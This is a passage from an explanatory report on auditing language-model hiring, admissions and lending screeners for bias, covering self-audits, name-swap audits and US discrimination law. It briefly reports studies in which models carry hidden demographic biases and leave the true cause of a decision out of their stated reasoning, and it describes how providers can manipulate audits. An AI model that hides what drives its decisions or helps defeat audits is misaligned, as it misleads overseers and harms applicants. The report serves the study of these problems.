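On the US census records, neutralising these features reversed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. If an auditor compared a reversed decision with an unreversed one, the reversed decision would have the larger shift 96% of the time. Closeness to the cut-off would identify the reversed decision 88% of the time, and group membership would do so 67% of the time. As before, the test uses the method's own reversals as the cases to find, which favours the method.

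The ranking helps most at the top of the list. Reviewers would find half of the wrongly rejected applicants by checking 1% of decisions, compared with 32% if they selected cases by group. To find 80%, they would have to check 34%.

Like Denise, one rejected applicant in the test was a non-white woman over 40. Her score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the substitution, enough to pass. The explanation attributed 9.8 points to her sex, 7.2 to her age and 4.5 to her race. These total only 21.5 points of the 38.2-point change because the explanation comes from a simplified linear model. The two scores are therefore better evidence than the breakdown.

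The paper tested the method on logistic regressions, which take separate fields as input and return the same score every time. A language model would be harder to audit this way. Denise's surname, postcode and chess club appear in ordinary text, and the auditor would have to choose replacements that don't make her look more or less qualified. They would also have to try several surnames and submit each version repeatedly, to check that the difference in results is larger than the model's normal variation.

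## What each audit catches, what it costs and how it can be manipulated

An auditor can run a self-audit and a name-swap test on the same real applications to compare their findings and costs. The name-swap test is cheaper and finds more when the auditor already knows which attribute to test. Either audit can be misleading if the company being audited controls the prompt, the sample or the published results.

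### One screening model and 2,000 applicants

An auditor can apply the comparison used in a correspondence audit to real applications by submitting each one twice, once under the applicant's own name and once under a name that signals another race. For 2,000 applicants, this takes 4,000 calls to the screening model. If 120 of them would have received the opposite decision under the other name, and the model's decisions are stable, the auditor finds all 120. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* states that its method also takes two calls per decision, and that every case it flags comes with a concrete pair showing the reversal.

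A self-audit takes three calls per applicant: one for the decision, one to request an edit, and one to test the edited application in a fresh context. For 2,000 applicants, that is 6,000 calls. The auditor finds an affected applicant only if the model proposes changing the name, and nobody has measured how often models do this. If the rate were 5%, the auditor would find six of the 120 affected applicants, using 1,000 calls per case found instead of 33.

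The third call removes false alarms. If the model also proposes new names for 50 applicants whose names made no difference, their decisions will stay the same and the auditor can discard those edits. But re-testing can't recover the 114 cases in which the name mattered but the model proposed changing something else. An auditor who treated the six confirmed cases as the total would conclude that names affected 0.3% of applicants, when the true figure is 6%.

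The balance changes as the list of attributes grows. The original decision serves for every comparison, so testing $k$ attributes one at a time takes

$$2{,}000 \times (1+k)$$

calls. With two attributes, such as race and age, the cost is 6,000 calls, the same as for the self-audit. With twenty, it is 42,000. The self-audit still costs 6,000, so it has an advantage only when the list of suspects is long or when nobody knows what should be on it.

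These figures assume that the model gives the same answer each time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of cultural clues in anonymised résumés, found little variation between repeated runs at a temperature of zero, but Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied at that setting. If two identical submissions received different decisions 2% of the time, about 38 of the 1,880 unaffected applicants would look affected. The auditor could identify them by running both versions of each discordant pair ten more times, which would add about 3,100 calls.

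An auditor who only wants to estimate the share of affected applicants can test a sample. Swapping names on 500 randomly chosen applications takes 1,000 calls and would typically place that share between about 4% and 8%.

The two audits also differ in what they can detect and how much access they need:

| | Self-audit | Correspondence audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown attributes | The model may name one that nobody suspected | Covers only the attributes the auditor lists |
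| Individual cases | Proves a case if changing the attribute alone reverses the decision | Finds affected applicants if the auditor uses real applications |
| Small effects | Usually misses them | Detects them with enough pairs |
| Proxies | The model may name one without showing what it stands for | Covers only the proxies the auditor lists |
| Access needed | A conversation with the model under the employer's prompt | A way to submit applications and see the decisions |
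| Independence | The audited model chooses the suspects | The auditor chooses the tests |

### Letting the model suggest and paired tests decide

A self-audit is much better at suggesting suspects than at counting cases, because a single mention is enough to put an attribute on the list. If the model proposes a new name in 5% of the 120 cases, and each proposal is independent of the others, the chance that it does so at least once is

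$$1-0.95^{120} \approx 99.8\%$$

In a random sample of 200 applicants, about 12 would be affected, and the chance would fall to 46%. If the model never proposes changing a name, whatever the reason, a larger sample won't help, so the auditor has to put race, sex, age and their known proxies on the list regardless of what the model proposes.

A combined audit of the 2,000 applicants could work like this:

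1. The auditor asks the screening model for an edit to every application and lists the features it changes. Other models and people who know the job can add suspects.
2. The auditor tests each suspect on 500 applications, changing only that feature, and applies McNemar's test with a threshold that becomes stricter as the list grows.
3. For any feature that passes, the auditor tests the other 1,500 applications to find the remaining individual cases.
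4. The auditor repeats the discordant pairs to remove chance reversals.

With 20 suspects, of which only the name passes, the first three steps take 15,500 calls, compared with 42,000 for testing every suspect on every applicant. About 30 of the 500 name pairs would be discordant. If 25 favoured one group and 5 the other, the result would be significant even after correction for 20 suspects. If they split evenly, McNemar's test would show no significant difference, even though changing the name had changed about 30 decisions. The auditor should therefore also repeat the discordant pairs for any protected attribute whose result is not significant.

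The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues has a similar design, except that an outside model suggests which attributes to test. Generating these suggestions for all three tasks took 90 requests and cost $1.19. Writing the altered applications cost about $1,250, and running the seven screening models on them cost about $3,500. The whole study took 3.9 million requests and cost $5,043, or about $97 for each of the 52 hidden effects. It would have cost about 50% more if the researchers had not stopped testing each attribute once the result was clear or a significant result had become very unlikely.

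For a new set of 1,000 applications and 100 suspects, preparation would cost an estimated $80 to $200, and each screening model would add $10 to $350. These are small sums for an employer. Because other sources can provide suspects for almost nothing, a self-audit is worth running only if the screening model identifies suspects that those sources miss. Nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

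Once a paired test confirms a suspected bias, further pairs can help explain it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't call for it. The preference might have been for a second language or for the ethnicity that Spanish suggests. The researchers therefore added fluent Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested them on four other models. Spanish raised acceptance rates by 3.5 to 5 percentage points. French and German had little consistent effect, and Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. This suggests that ethnicity plays some part, but the evidence is weak because none of the effects remained statistically significant after the study's full correction for multiple tests.

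### Planting a known bias

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be fair or the audit may be too weak. To find out which, the auditor can plant a bias in a copy of the system, for example by adding an instruction to prefer applicants with a certain hobby, and run the whole audit on the copy.

This control tests each part of the combined design separately. The paired tests should detect the hobby's effect. The auditor can also replace the assumed 5% with a measurement by counting how often the model's own edits change the hobby in cases where the hobby decided the outcome. That measurement would probably be too favourable, because the model can read a planted instruction in its prompt but can't read a bias it learned in training.

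A control can also show which part of an audit failed. Arcuschin and colleagues' search missed six planted biases, although all six had produced significant effects in the paired tests. The search discarded them because the detector wrongly classified them as cited in the model's reasoning. An auditor who looked only for effects on the decisions, and ignored the model's stated reasoning, would have caught all 40 planted biases.

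The planted bias should be about as small as the smallest bias that matters, because an audit can detect large planted gaps and still miss small ones, as Vohra and Ravikiran's audit did.

### When the audited company controls the audit

An employer that audits itself chooses the prompt, the distance measure and the sample, and each choice can change the result without anyone falsifying a number.

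In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, adding "use no bias" to the prompt removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. If an employer audited its model with such an instruction but deployed it without one, the published result would be accurate for the audited system but might not hold for the deployed one. Vohra and Ravikiran similarly warn that passing an audit in one format doesn't certify the model for other formats in which a company may use it.

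The distance measure matters mainly in a self-audit, where it can hide discrimination, as Gower's distance did in the earlier example. An employer that tried several measures and kept the one with the most reassuring edits could truthfully say that every edit was minimal. The auditor should commit to a measure before seeing any edits.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest company can sometimes pass an audit by choosing which of its records the auditor sees. The chosen sample can meet the usual 0.8 threshold for disparate impact and pass statistical checks for representativeness, even though the full records fall below that threshold. The paper compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected test conditions and temporarily ran cleaner. A regulator with the full records can calculate the disparate impact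 ratio directly, so outsiders should either draw the sample themselves or be able to inspect all the records it came from.

Choosing the sample doesn't help if the company alters the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines audits that run through an interface the provider controls. One partial safeguard is to include check queries whose correct answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from the provider's public service. In the simplest case, where the provider alters a share $a$ of all answers and the auditor notices any altered answer to a check query, the chance of detection with $k$ check queries is

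$$1-(1-a)^k$$

To hide all 120 affected applicants, the provider would have to alter at least 120 of the 4,000 answers, or 3%. With 100 check queries, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of noticing, if the provider couldn't tell those queries from the rest. According to the paper, adding more check queries is often impractical or too expensive. The paper also finds that manipulation is easier when one group is small, which is a reason to include similar numbers from each group.

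A single auditor seldom has enough realistic applications, so *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) has several auditors pool their results. To protect confidential files, each auditor shares only how many people in each group were tested and how many were accepted. The others can't verify those counts, so an auditor secretly working for the provider could report false ones.

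In a simulated audit by Biswas and colleagues of a model that flags toxic comments, the true gap between two religious groups was 23 percentage points. With 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make the model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore collect the counts over many rounds and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent over time. With this defence, models with moderate or large gaps never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models with small gaps remained harder to judge correctly.

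### Explanations that look fair when decisions are not

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) defined the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed that a company could explain an unfair model with a short list of rules that closely matched the model's decisions but looked considerably fairer.

Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built loan and crime-prediction models that seemed to require similar changes from both groups, but gave some groups a hidden route to a favourable decision that required changes up to 20 times smaller. This did not make the models less accurate, so checking accuracy would not have exposed them. Search methods such as the one by Wachter and colleagues produced the edits, and the experiments did not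 include language models.

More recent theory suggests that better explanation methods can't fully solve this. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes proofs that, under certain conditions, an explanation method can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. Publishing the model's decisions doesn't help if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. Explanations are still useful in practice, according to the review.

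A self-audit may be especially easy to manipulate, because the employer writes the prompt under which the model explains itself. When Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo adopt a political identity and keep it hidden, the identity changed the model's answers but never appeared in its reasoning. An employer could also cause omissions by accident. A prompt that forbids the model to consider race might make it less likely to mention race in an edit, even if race affected the decision. Paired tests avoid this problem because they compare decisions and ignore the model's explanations.

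### Selective reporting

A company can also mislead by running many honest tests and publishing only the favourable ones. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report those that reach statistical significance. A company might calculate several measures of fairness and omit the ones its model fails, or add and remove attributes until a measure improves. Self-audits also allow selective reporting, because a model may return a different edit that changes the decision each time it is asked. The employer could keep the edit that gives Denise more experience and discard the one that changes her surname.

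The usual protection is to commit to a plan in advance and publish every result. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before collecting data and reported five later additions separately.

Audits can go unreported even under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish annual bias audits of certain hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the others didn't use such a tool, had decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or had run an audit and withheld the result. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller has since called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

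*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits from 44 published reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's, so employers did not suppress every unfavourable figure. But some audits used invented data, including applicant scores from a random-number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that had published the report.

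In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme possibilities. If $n$ people in a group applied, $s$ of them succeeded, and $x$ further applicants have no recorded group, then

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could range from 27% to 60%, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. A name-swap test avoids this problem because the auditor assigns the names and doesn't need to know anyone's actual race or sex.

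### Changes after the audit and tools that hide the model

Even an honest audit can become outdated when the company changes its system. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company can make harmful changes to its model after a one-time audit, and calls for continuing checks. A new prompt can also change the decisions of the same model, as it did for Gemma 2 in the college-admissions experiment. An auditor could repeat a test of 500 name pairs after every change to the model, prompt or cut-off, which would take 1,000 calls each time. Using new applications in each round would prevent the company from adjusting its system to applications it had already seen.

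In New York, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had finished checking their data.

Employers often lease their hiring software, and *Null Compliance* reports that neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's systems. If a product returns only a score, the auditor can't ask the model for an edit, so a self-audit is impossible. Querying a public version of the underlying model would not be equivalent, because it lacks the vendor's prompt and other components. An auditor can still run a correspondence audit through the ordinary application form, but this tests the whole hiring process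 and can't show which component caused a gap.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole process, or how the auditor should get access. Gerchick and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run any test without seeing the vendor's weights.

### What an outsider needs to repeat the audit

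The study by Vohra and Ravikiran is a useful model for record-keeping. They released their code, prompts and raw responses, and they recorded departures from their own plan. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not allow them to switch off its reasoning, so they used the lowest setting and reported how much reasoning it did. To repeat an audit of a deployed screening model, an outsider would need:

- the exact version of the model, the service that ran it, and the dates of the audit
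- the complete prompt, and any changes the software makes to an application before the model reads it
- the temperature, reasoning settings, output format and rules for retrying failed requests
- the cut-off or ranking rule that turns the model's output into a decision
- the applications, how the auditor selected them, and which ones the auditor left out
- every altered application and every raw answer, including repeats and failures
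- for a self-audit, the wording of the request for an edit and the distance measure
- the original plan, with its list of attributes and statistical tests, and any later changes
- who ran the audit, who paid for it, and what access the auditor had.

Applications contain personal information, so an employer can't simply publish them. It could publish totals for each group and let an independent auditor inspect the files, but totals aren't enough to resolve an individual complaint. To check Denise's rejection, an outsider needs her application and a preserved copy of the system that screened it.

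## Self-audits as evidence in discrimination cases

Suppose Denise obtains her application and a preserved copy of the system that rejected her, and her lawyer's expert finds that the application passes when her surname is replaced with one common among white Americans. This would be strong evidence for her, because American courts already use a very similar test to decide what caused an employer's decision. A self-audit that found nothing would be much weaker evidence for the employer.

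### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, forbids employers to reject applicants "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks this law if a protected attribute was a but-for cause of its decision, meaning that the decision would have been different without it. National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes Justice Gorsuch's description of the test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A decision can have several but-for causes, and an employer can't avoid liability by pointing to another.

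A discordant pair applies this test to a model. If only the surname differs and the decision reverses, the surname was a but-for cause of the rejection, even though two more years of experience would also have got Denise through. The employer might argue that the model reacted to social class rather than race, so the expert should try several surnames from each group.

No reported US decision appears to have depended on counterfactual tests of a language model. In the closest case, which involved simpler software, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant had resubmitted the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.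 iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023, so no court ruled on the test.

One pair was convincing there because the software followed a fixed rule. A language model's answers can vary, so the expert has to compare rates. Write $r_1$ for the rejection rate under Denise's own name and $r_2$ for the rate under white names. The share of rejections under her own name that depended on the name is then at least

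$$\frac{r_1-r_2}{r_1}$$

If an applicant is rejected in 60 of 100 runs under her own name and 20 of 100 under white names, at least 40 of the 60 rejections depended on the name. That share, two-thirds, meets the civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not. If she is rejected 35 times under white names, the share is at least 42%, and the test alone doesn't show that a given rejection probably depended on her name. Some courts use the same arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals, where they ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk of disease.

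The parties can also disagree about what the "one thing" is. *Bostock* concerned workers fired for being gay or transgender. Gorsuch compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, so that only their sex differed. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two also differ in sexual orientation. An auditor who changes Denise's sex must similarly choose whether to change her women's chess club too, and the safest course is to run both versions and report the results of each.

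Changing one trait at a time can miss discrimination based on a combination of traits, as in the earlier example of a bonus only for white men. Some appeals courts have accepted claims of this kind from women of colour, so an expert should also test changing traits together.

### Motivating factors and intent

Title VII also has an easier standard, which Congress added in 1991. An applicant can establish a violation by showing that a protected attribute "was a motivating factor for any employment practice", even if other factors played a part (quoted in archived EEOC guidance).

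In the earlier scoring example, the applicant with 55 points would have failed even with the favoured group's three-point bonus. Her group was therefore not a but-for cause of the rejection, but the missing bonus is evidence that her group was a motivating factor. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, the court can still declare a violation, order the employer to change its practice and award legal fees, but it can't award damages or order the employer to hire her.

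Denise, with 57 points, would have passed had she belonged to the favoured group. A paired test therefore helps establish the violation in both cases and shows which of the two women could recover damages. A self-audit that records only reversed decisions would miss the other applicant's claim.

Other laws have different standards:

| Law | Decisions and traits covered | What an individual must show for disparate treatment | Can individuals sue over disparate impact? |
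|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Jobs; race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Motivating factor or but-for cause | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Jobs; age 40 and over | But-for cause | Courts disagree about job applicants |
| Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Contracts, including jobs and loans; race | But-for cause | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit; race, sex, age, marital status and others | Different treatment on a prohibited basis | Disputed |
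| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Federally funded universities; race, colour, national origin | Intentional discrimination | No |

If Denise's age lowered her score but didn't decide the outcome, she would have no disparate treatment claim under federal age law.

To win a disparate treatment claim in employment, an applicant has to prove intent as well as causation. An employer could say that it never meant the model to consider race and didn't know that it did. Denise could answer that the employer handed the decision to a system that treated her differently because of her race, which is what Title VII forbids. Appeals courts have not settled this question for language models. The employer's position weakens if it keeps using the model unchanged after seeing an audit in which changing the applicant's race repeatedly reversed the decision.

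### A clean self-audit as a defence

An employer might offer the court a self-audit in which no edit changed an applicant's race or sex. Such an audit doesn't show that those attributes had no effect, since the smallest edit can leave out a factor that decided the outcome. Under *Bostock*, the employer also can't defend itself by showing that more experience would have reversed the decision. On her own claim, Denise's expert could rebut the whole audit by running a single pair repeatedly.

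Good results for a group don't defeat an individual claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't defend a discriminatory promotion test by showing that Black candidates did well in the process overall, because Title VII protects individuals.

California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence for a discrimination claim or defence. The quality, recency and scope of the testing are also relevant, as are its results and the employer's response to them. A correspondence audit large enough to rule out all but a very small gap would carry some weight under this standard. A self-audit would probably carry less, because the model chose which attributes to examine.

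Blaming the software is unlikely to work either. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### What disparate impact claims need

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, which makes it better suited to software, but it does require evidence about groups. Under Title VII, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

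Suppose the model in Denise's case passes 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 140 of 400 Black applicants. The pass rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.7. When the expert deletes every postcode and reruns the model, the model passes 480 white applicants and 184 Black applicants, and the ratio rises to 0.96. This comparison shows that using postcodes caused most of the gap, and it suggests screening without them as an alternative. If the employer says it used postcodes to estimate commuting time, Denise can propose asking applicants whether they can reach the office on time.

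A self-audit might have identified postcodes as a possible problem, but it could not have supplied the pass rates. Swapping names would not have revealed the problem, because the model would have penalised the postcode under any name.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on that theory. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes a "fractured legal landscape" since the order. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue.

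### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring software is a private lawsuit of this kind. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him, some within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

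In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. The federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have held the opposite, according to HR Dive. By July she had also refused Workday permission to appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

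The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring claims on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

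Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not a feature discriminated. In 2024, by the plaintiffs' figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every thirteen applications. Comparing each group's pass rates with the feature on and off would be far more informative.

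A paired test could help establish causation. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and an expert could replace it with a comparable college and see whether his match score changed. The test would not supply the ages missing from the data. In its *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025) order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no group membership data for the material it used to evaluate bias.

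### Models that favour women and minorities

Most of the recent hiring models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black candidates and women, and Arcuschin and colleagues found similar preferences in hiring, lending and admissions. These preferences create legal risk just as a preference for white men would.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her, giving both jobs to gay colleagues. The lower courts had required members of a majority group to produce additional evidence that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. A white man whose application reliably passes only under a Black woman's name has the same kind of evidence as Denise and, after *Ames*, must meet the same standard.

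A small average preference can affect many people. If a model accepts women three percentage points more often than identical men, a net total of about 300 of every 10,000 male applicants lose an interview because of their sex. The EEOC may also be more likely to act for these men than for applicants harmed by a neutral rule, because it has made discrimination connected with diversity programmes a priority since 2025.

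An employer can't safely correct a group's disadvantage by adding points to its scores. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city had discriminated when it threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few minority candidates had passed, without strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact. Removing an unjustified criterion, such as postcode, for everyone is much easier to defend.

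For universities, the main case is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It applied the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds public universities, and Title VI, which also binds private ones that take federal money. Grok 4.1 Fast counted an applicant's probable minority status in her favour because it would add diversity, which is the kind of reason the ruling forbids. A paired test that confirmed the effect would be strong evidence against a university that used the model.

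The ruling allows a university to credit an applicant for qualities such as courage in overcoming discrimination, provided it treats her as an individual and not as a member of a race. This makes some paired tests hard to design. If an essay describes racism that the applicant faced at school, the auditor can't change her race without also changing the experience that the university may lawfully credit. An application that signals race only through a name is easier to test.

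Not every preference in admissions is unlawful. Nghiem and colleagues found that models favoured applicants who were eligible for fee waivers or first in their family to attend college, and neither is a protected attribute. Federal law on sex discrimination in education also exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges, so a decision there that reverses when the applicant's sex is changed might not break any federal rule.

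### Lending decisions

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, which implements the Act, disparate treatment is illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate, so intent is much less of an obstacle than in employment cases. If a lender used GPT-4 Turbo with the stated-race prompt from Bowen and colleagues' experiment, a rejected Black applicant could use a discordant pair as direct evidence of a violation. The Act also covers interest rates, so an applicant approved on worse terms because of her race would also have a claim.

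A credit decision that reverses when the applicant's age is changed is not automatically unlawful, because Regulation B lets a statistically sound credit-scoring system use age, as long as the system doesn't count age against applicants aged 62 or over. But a lender would have trouble showing that a general-purpose language model meets the regulation's statistical standard, which requires a system to be developed from data on real borrowers and regularly revalidated.

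Disparate impact claims have a less certain legal basis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act than in employment law. The Act doesn't expressly mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation. Mortgage applicants can also bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court accepted in 2015.

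### Can a company keep its audit secret?

Lenders have a special privilege for certain self-tests, which Congress created to encourage them to look for discrimination. When it applies, neither a government agency nor an applicant can obtain the results or use them in a case under the Act. Regulation B sets several conditions:

- The lender runs the test voluntarily, specifically to check its compliance with the Act.
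- The test creates information that the lender couldn't get from its loan files or other credit records.
- If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender takes appropriate corrective action.
- The lender keeps the required records, doesn't disclose the results voluntarily and doesn't use them as a defence.

One example of a qualifying test in the commentary is sending testers who pose as borrowers. A statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify because it creates no new facts.

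Generated edits fall between the two examples. Editing invented applications and running the model on them closely resembles using testers. Edits to real applications also produce decisions that no loan file contains, so they may qualify for the privilege, though an opponent could argue that the lender derived those decisions from its files. Either way, the original application and decision stay unprotected. The privilege also shouldn't apply if the lender generates edits while underwriting a loan or to explain rejections to customers, because it isn't testing specifically for compliance.

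The commentary was written with human testers in mind, so a lender would take a risk by assuming that counterfactual edits qualify for the privilege. Even if the privilege applied, an outsider with access to the model could still run the same tests.

Title VII has no such privilege, but employers and vendors can sometimes use attorney-client privilege. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data, code and results, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the testing was for legal advice rather than business purposes, and Workday had not given the results to a regulator. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias.

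Judge Lin upheld the decision in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written for lawyers who defend employers, treats the case as an example to follow. But it warns that a company that cites favourable test results in its defence risks losing the privilege, and it expects routine audits for regulators to be harder to protect.

Unlike a lender under Regulation B, an employer doesn't have to fix anything to claim this privilege. It could learn from a confidential audit that its model rejects people because of race, leave the model in place and still keep the audit from applicants. But it can't use the privilege to withhold the underlying facts. Beeler ordered Workday to hand over the workforce reports it had prepared for the government, since Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring. She did not order it to produce its customers' applicant data, because the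 plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled that data.

### Getting the evidence before a jury

Suppose the screening model is asked for an edit and replies that Denise would have passed with a white surname. The reply isn't testimony, because a model can't take an oath or be cross-examined. The federal hearsay rules, which limit the use of statements made outside court, cover statements by people. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules also considers hearsay law a poor fit for AI output.

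The reply is also not automatically an admission by the employer, even though the employer runs the model. It becomes one if the employer adopts it, for example by sending it to Denise as the explanation for her rejection, and she could then use it against the employer. The employer could not use the same rule to rely on a favourable explanation, because the rule covers only statements offered against the party that made or adopted them.

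In most cases, then, an expert has to defend the method that produced the audit's output. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. Courts commonly consider whether anyone has tested a method and how often it goes wrong.

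An expert who claimed that a model's edits reveal its real reasons would have difficulty meeting this standard, since most of the minimal edits that Mayne and colleagues tested in 2025 failed to reverse the decision. The expert would have a much stronger case if they used the edits only to identify factors that might affect the decision, and then ran paired tests. Their opinion would rest on observed decisions, and the employer's expert could repeat the tests. The employer could still challenge the choice of names, the number of runs or any difference between the tested system and the one that rejected Denise.

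Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if a party presents AI output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who only typed in the question. The committee proposed Rule 707 to hold such output to Rule 702's standard of reliability. After public comments from August 2025 to February 2026, the committee decided in May not to put the rule forward and prepared a revised draft for further study.

The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, with exceptions for other convincing proof such as validation tests. Furman's report lists questions for judges, including whether anyone can reproduce the output and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. An employer that offered a self-audit but refused outsiders access to the model would have weak answers to both questions. A party that had planted known biases in the system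 and measured how many the audit found could at least report an error rate.

Rule 707 is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a judge in Denise's case would have to decide under the existing rules whether a jury could see a model's explanation without an expert to defend it.

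## Legal duties to explain and audit automated decisions

Some laws entitle applicants to an explanation without a lawsuit, and others require companies to test their systems for bias. None of the laws below mentions self-generated counterfactuals, but a tested one could help a company explain a decision in Europe or find the reasons for refusing a loan in the United States. It would not replace a required bias audit.

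### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

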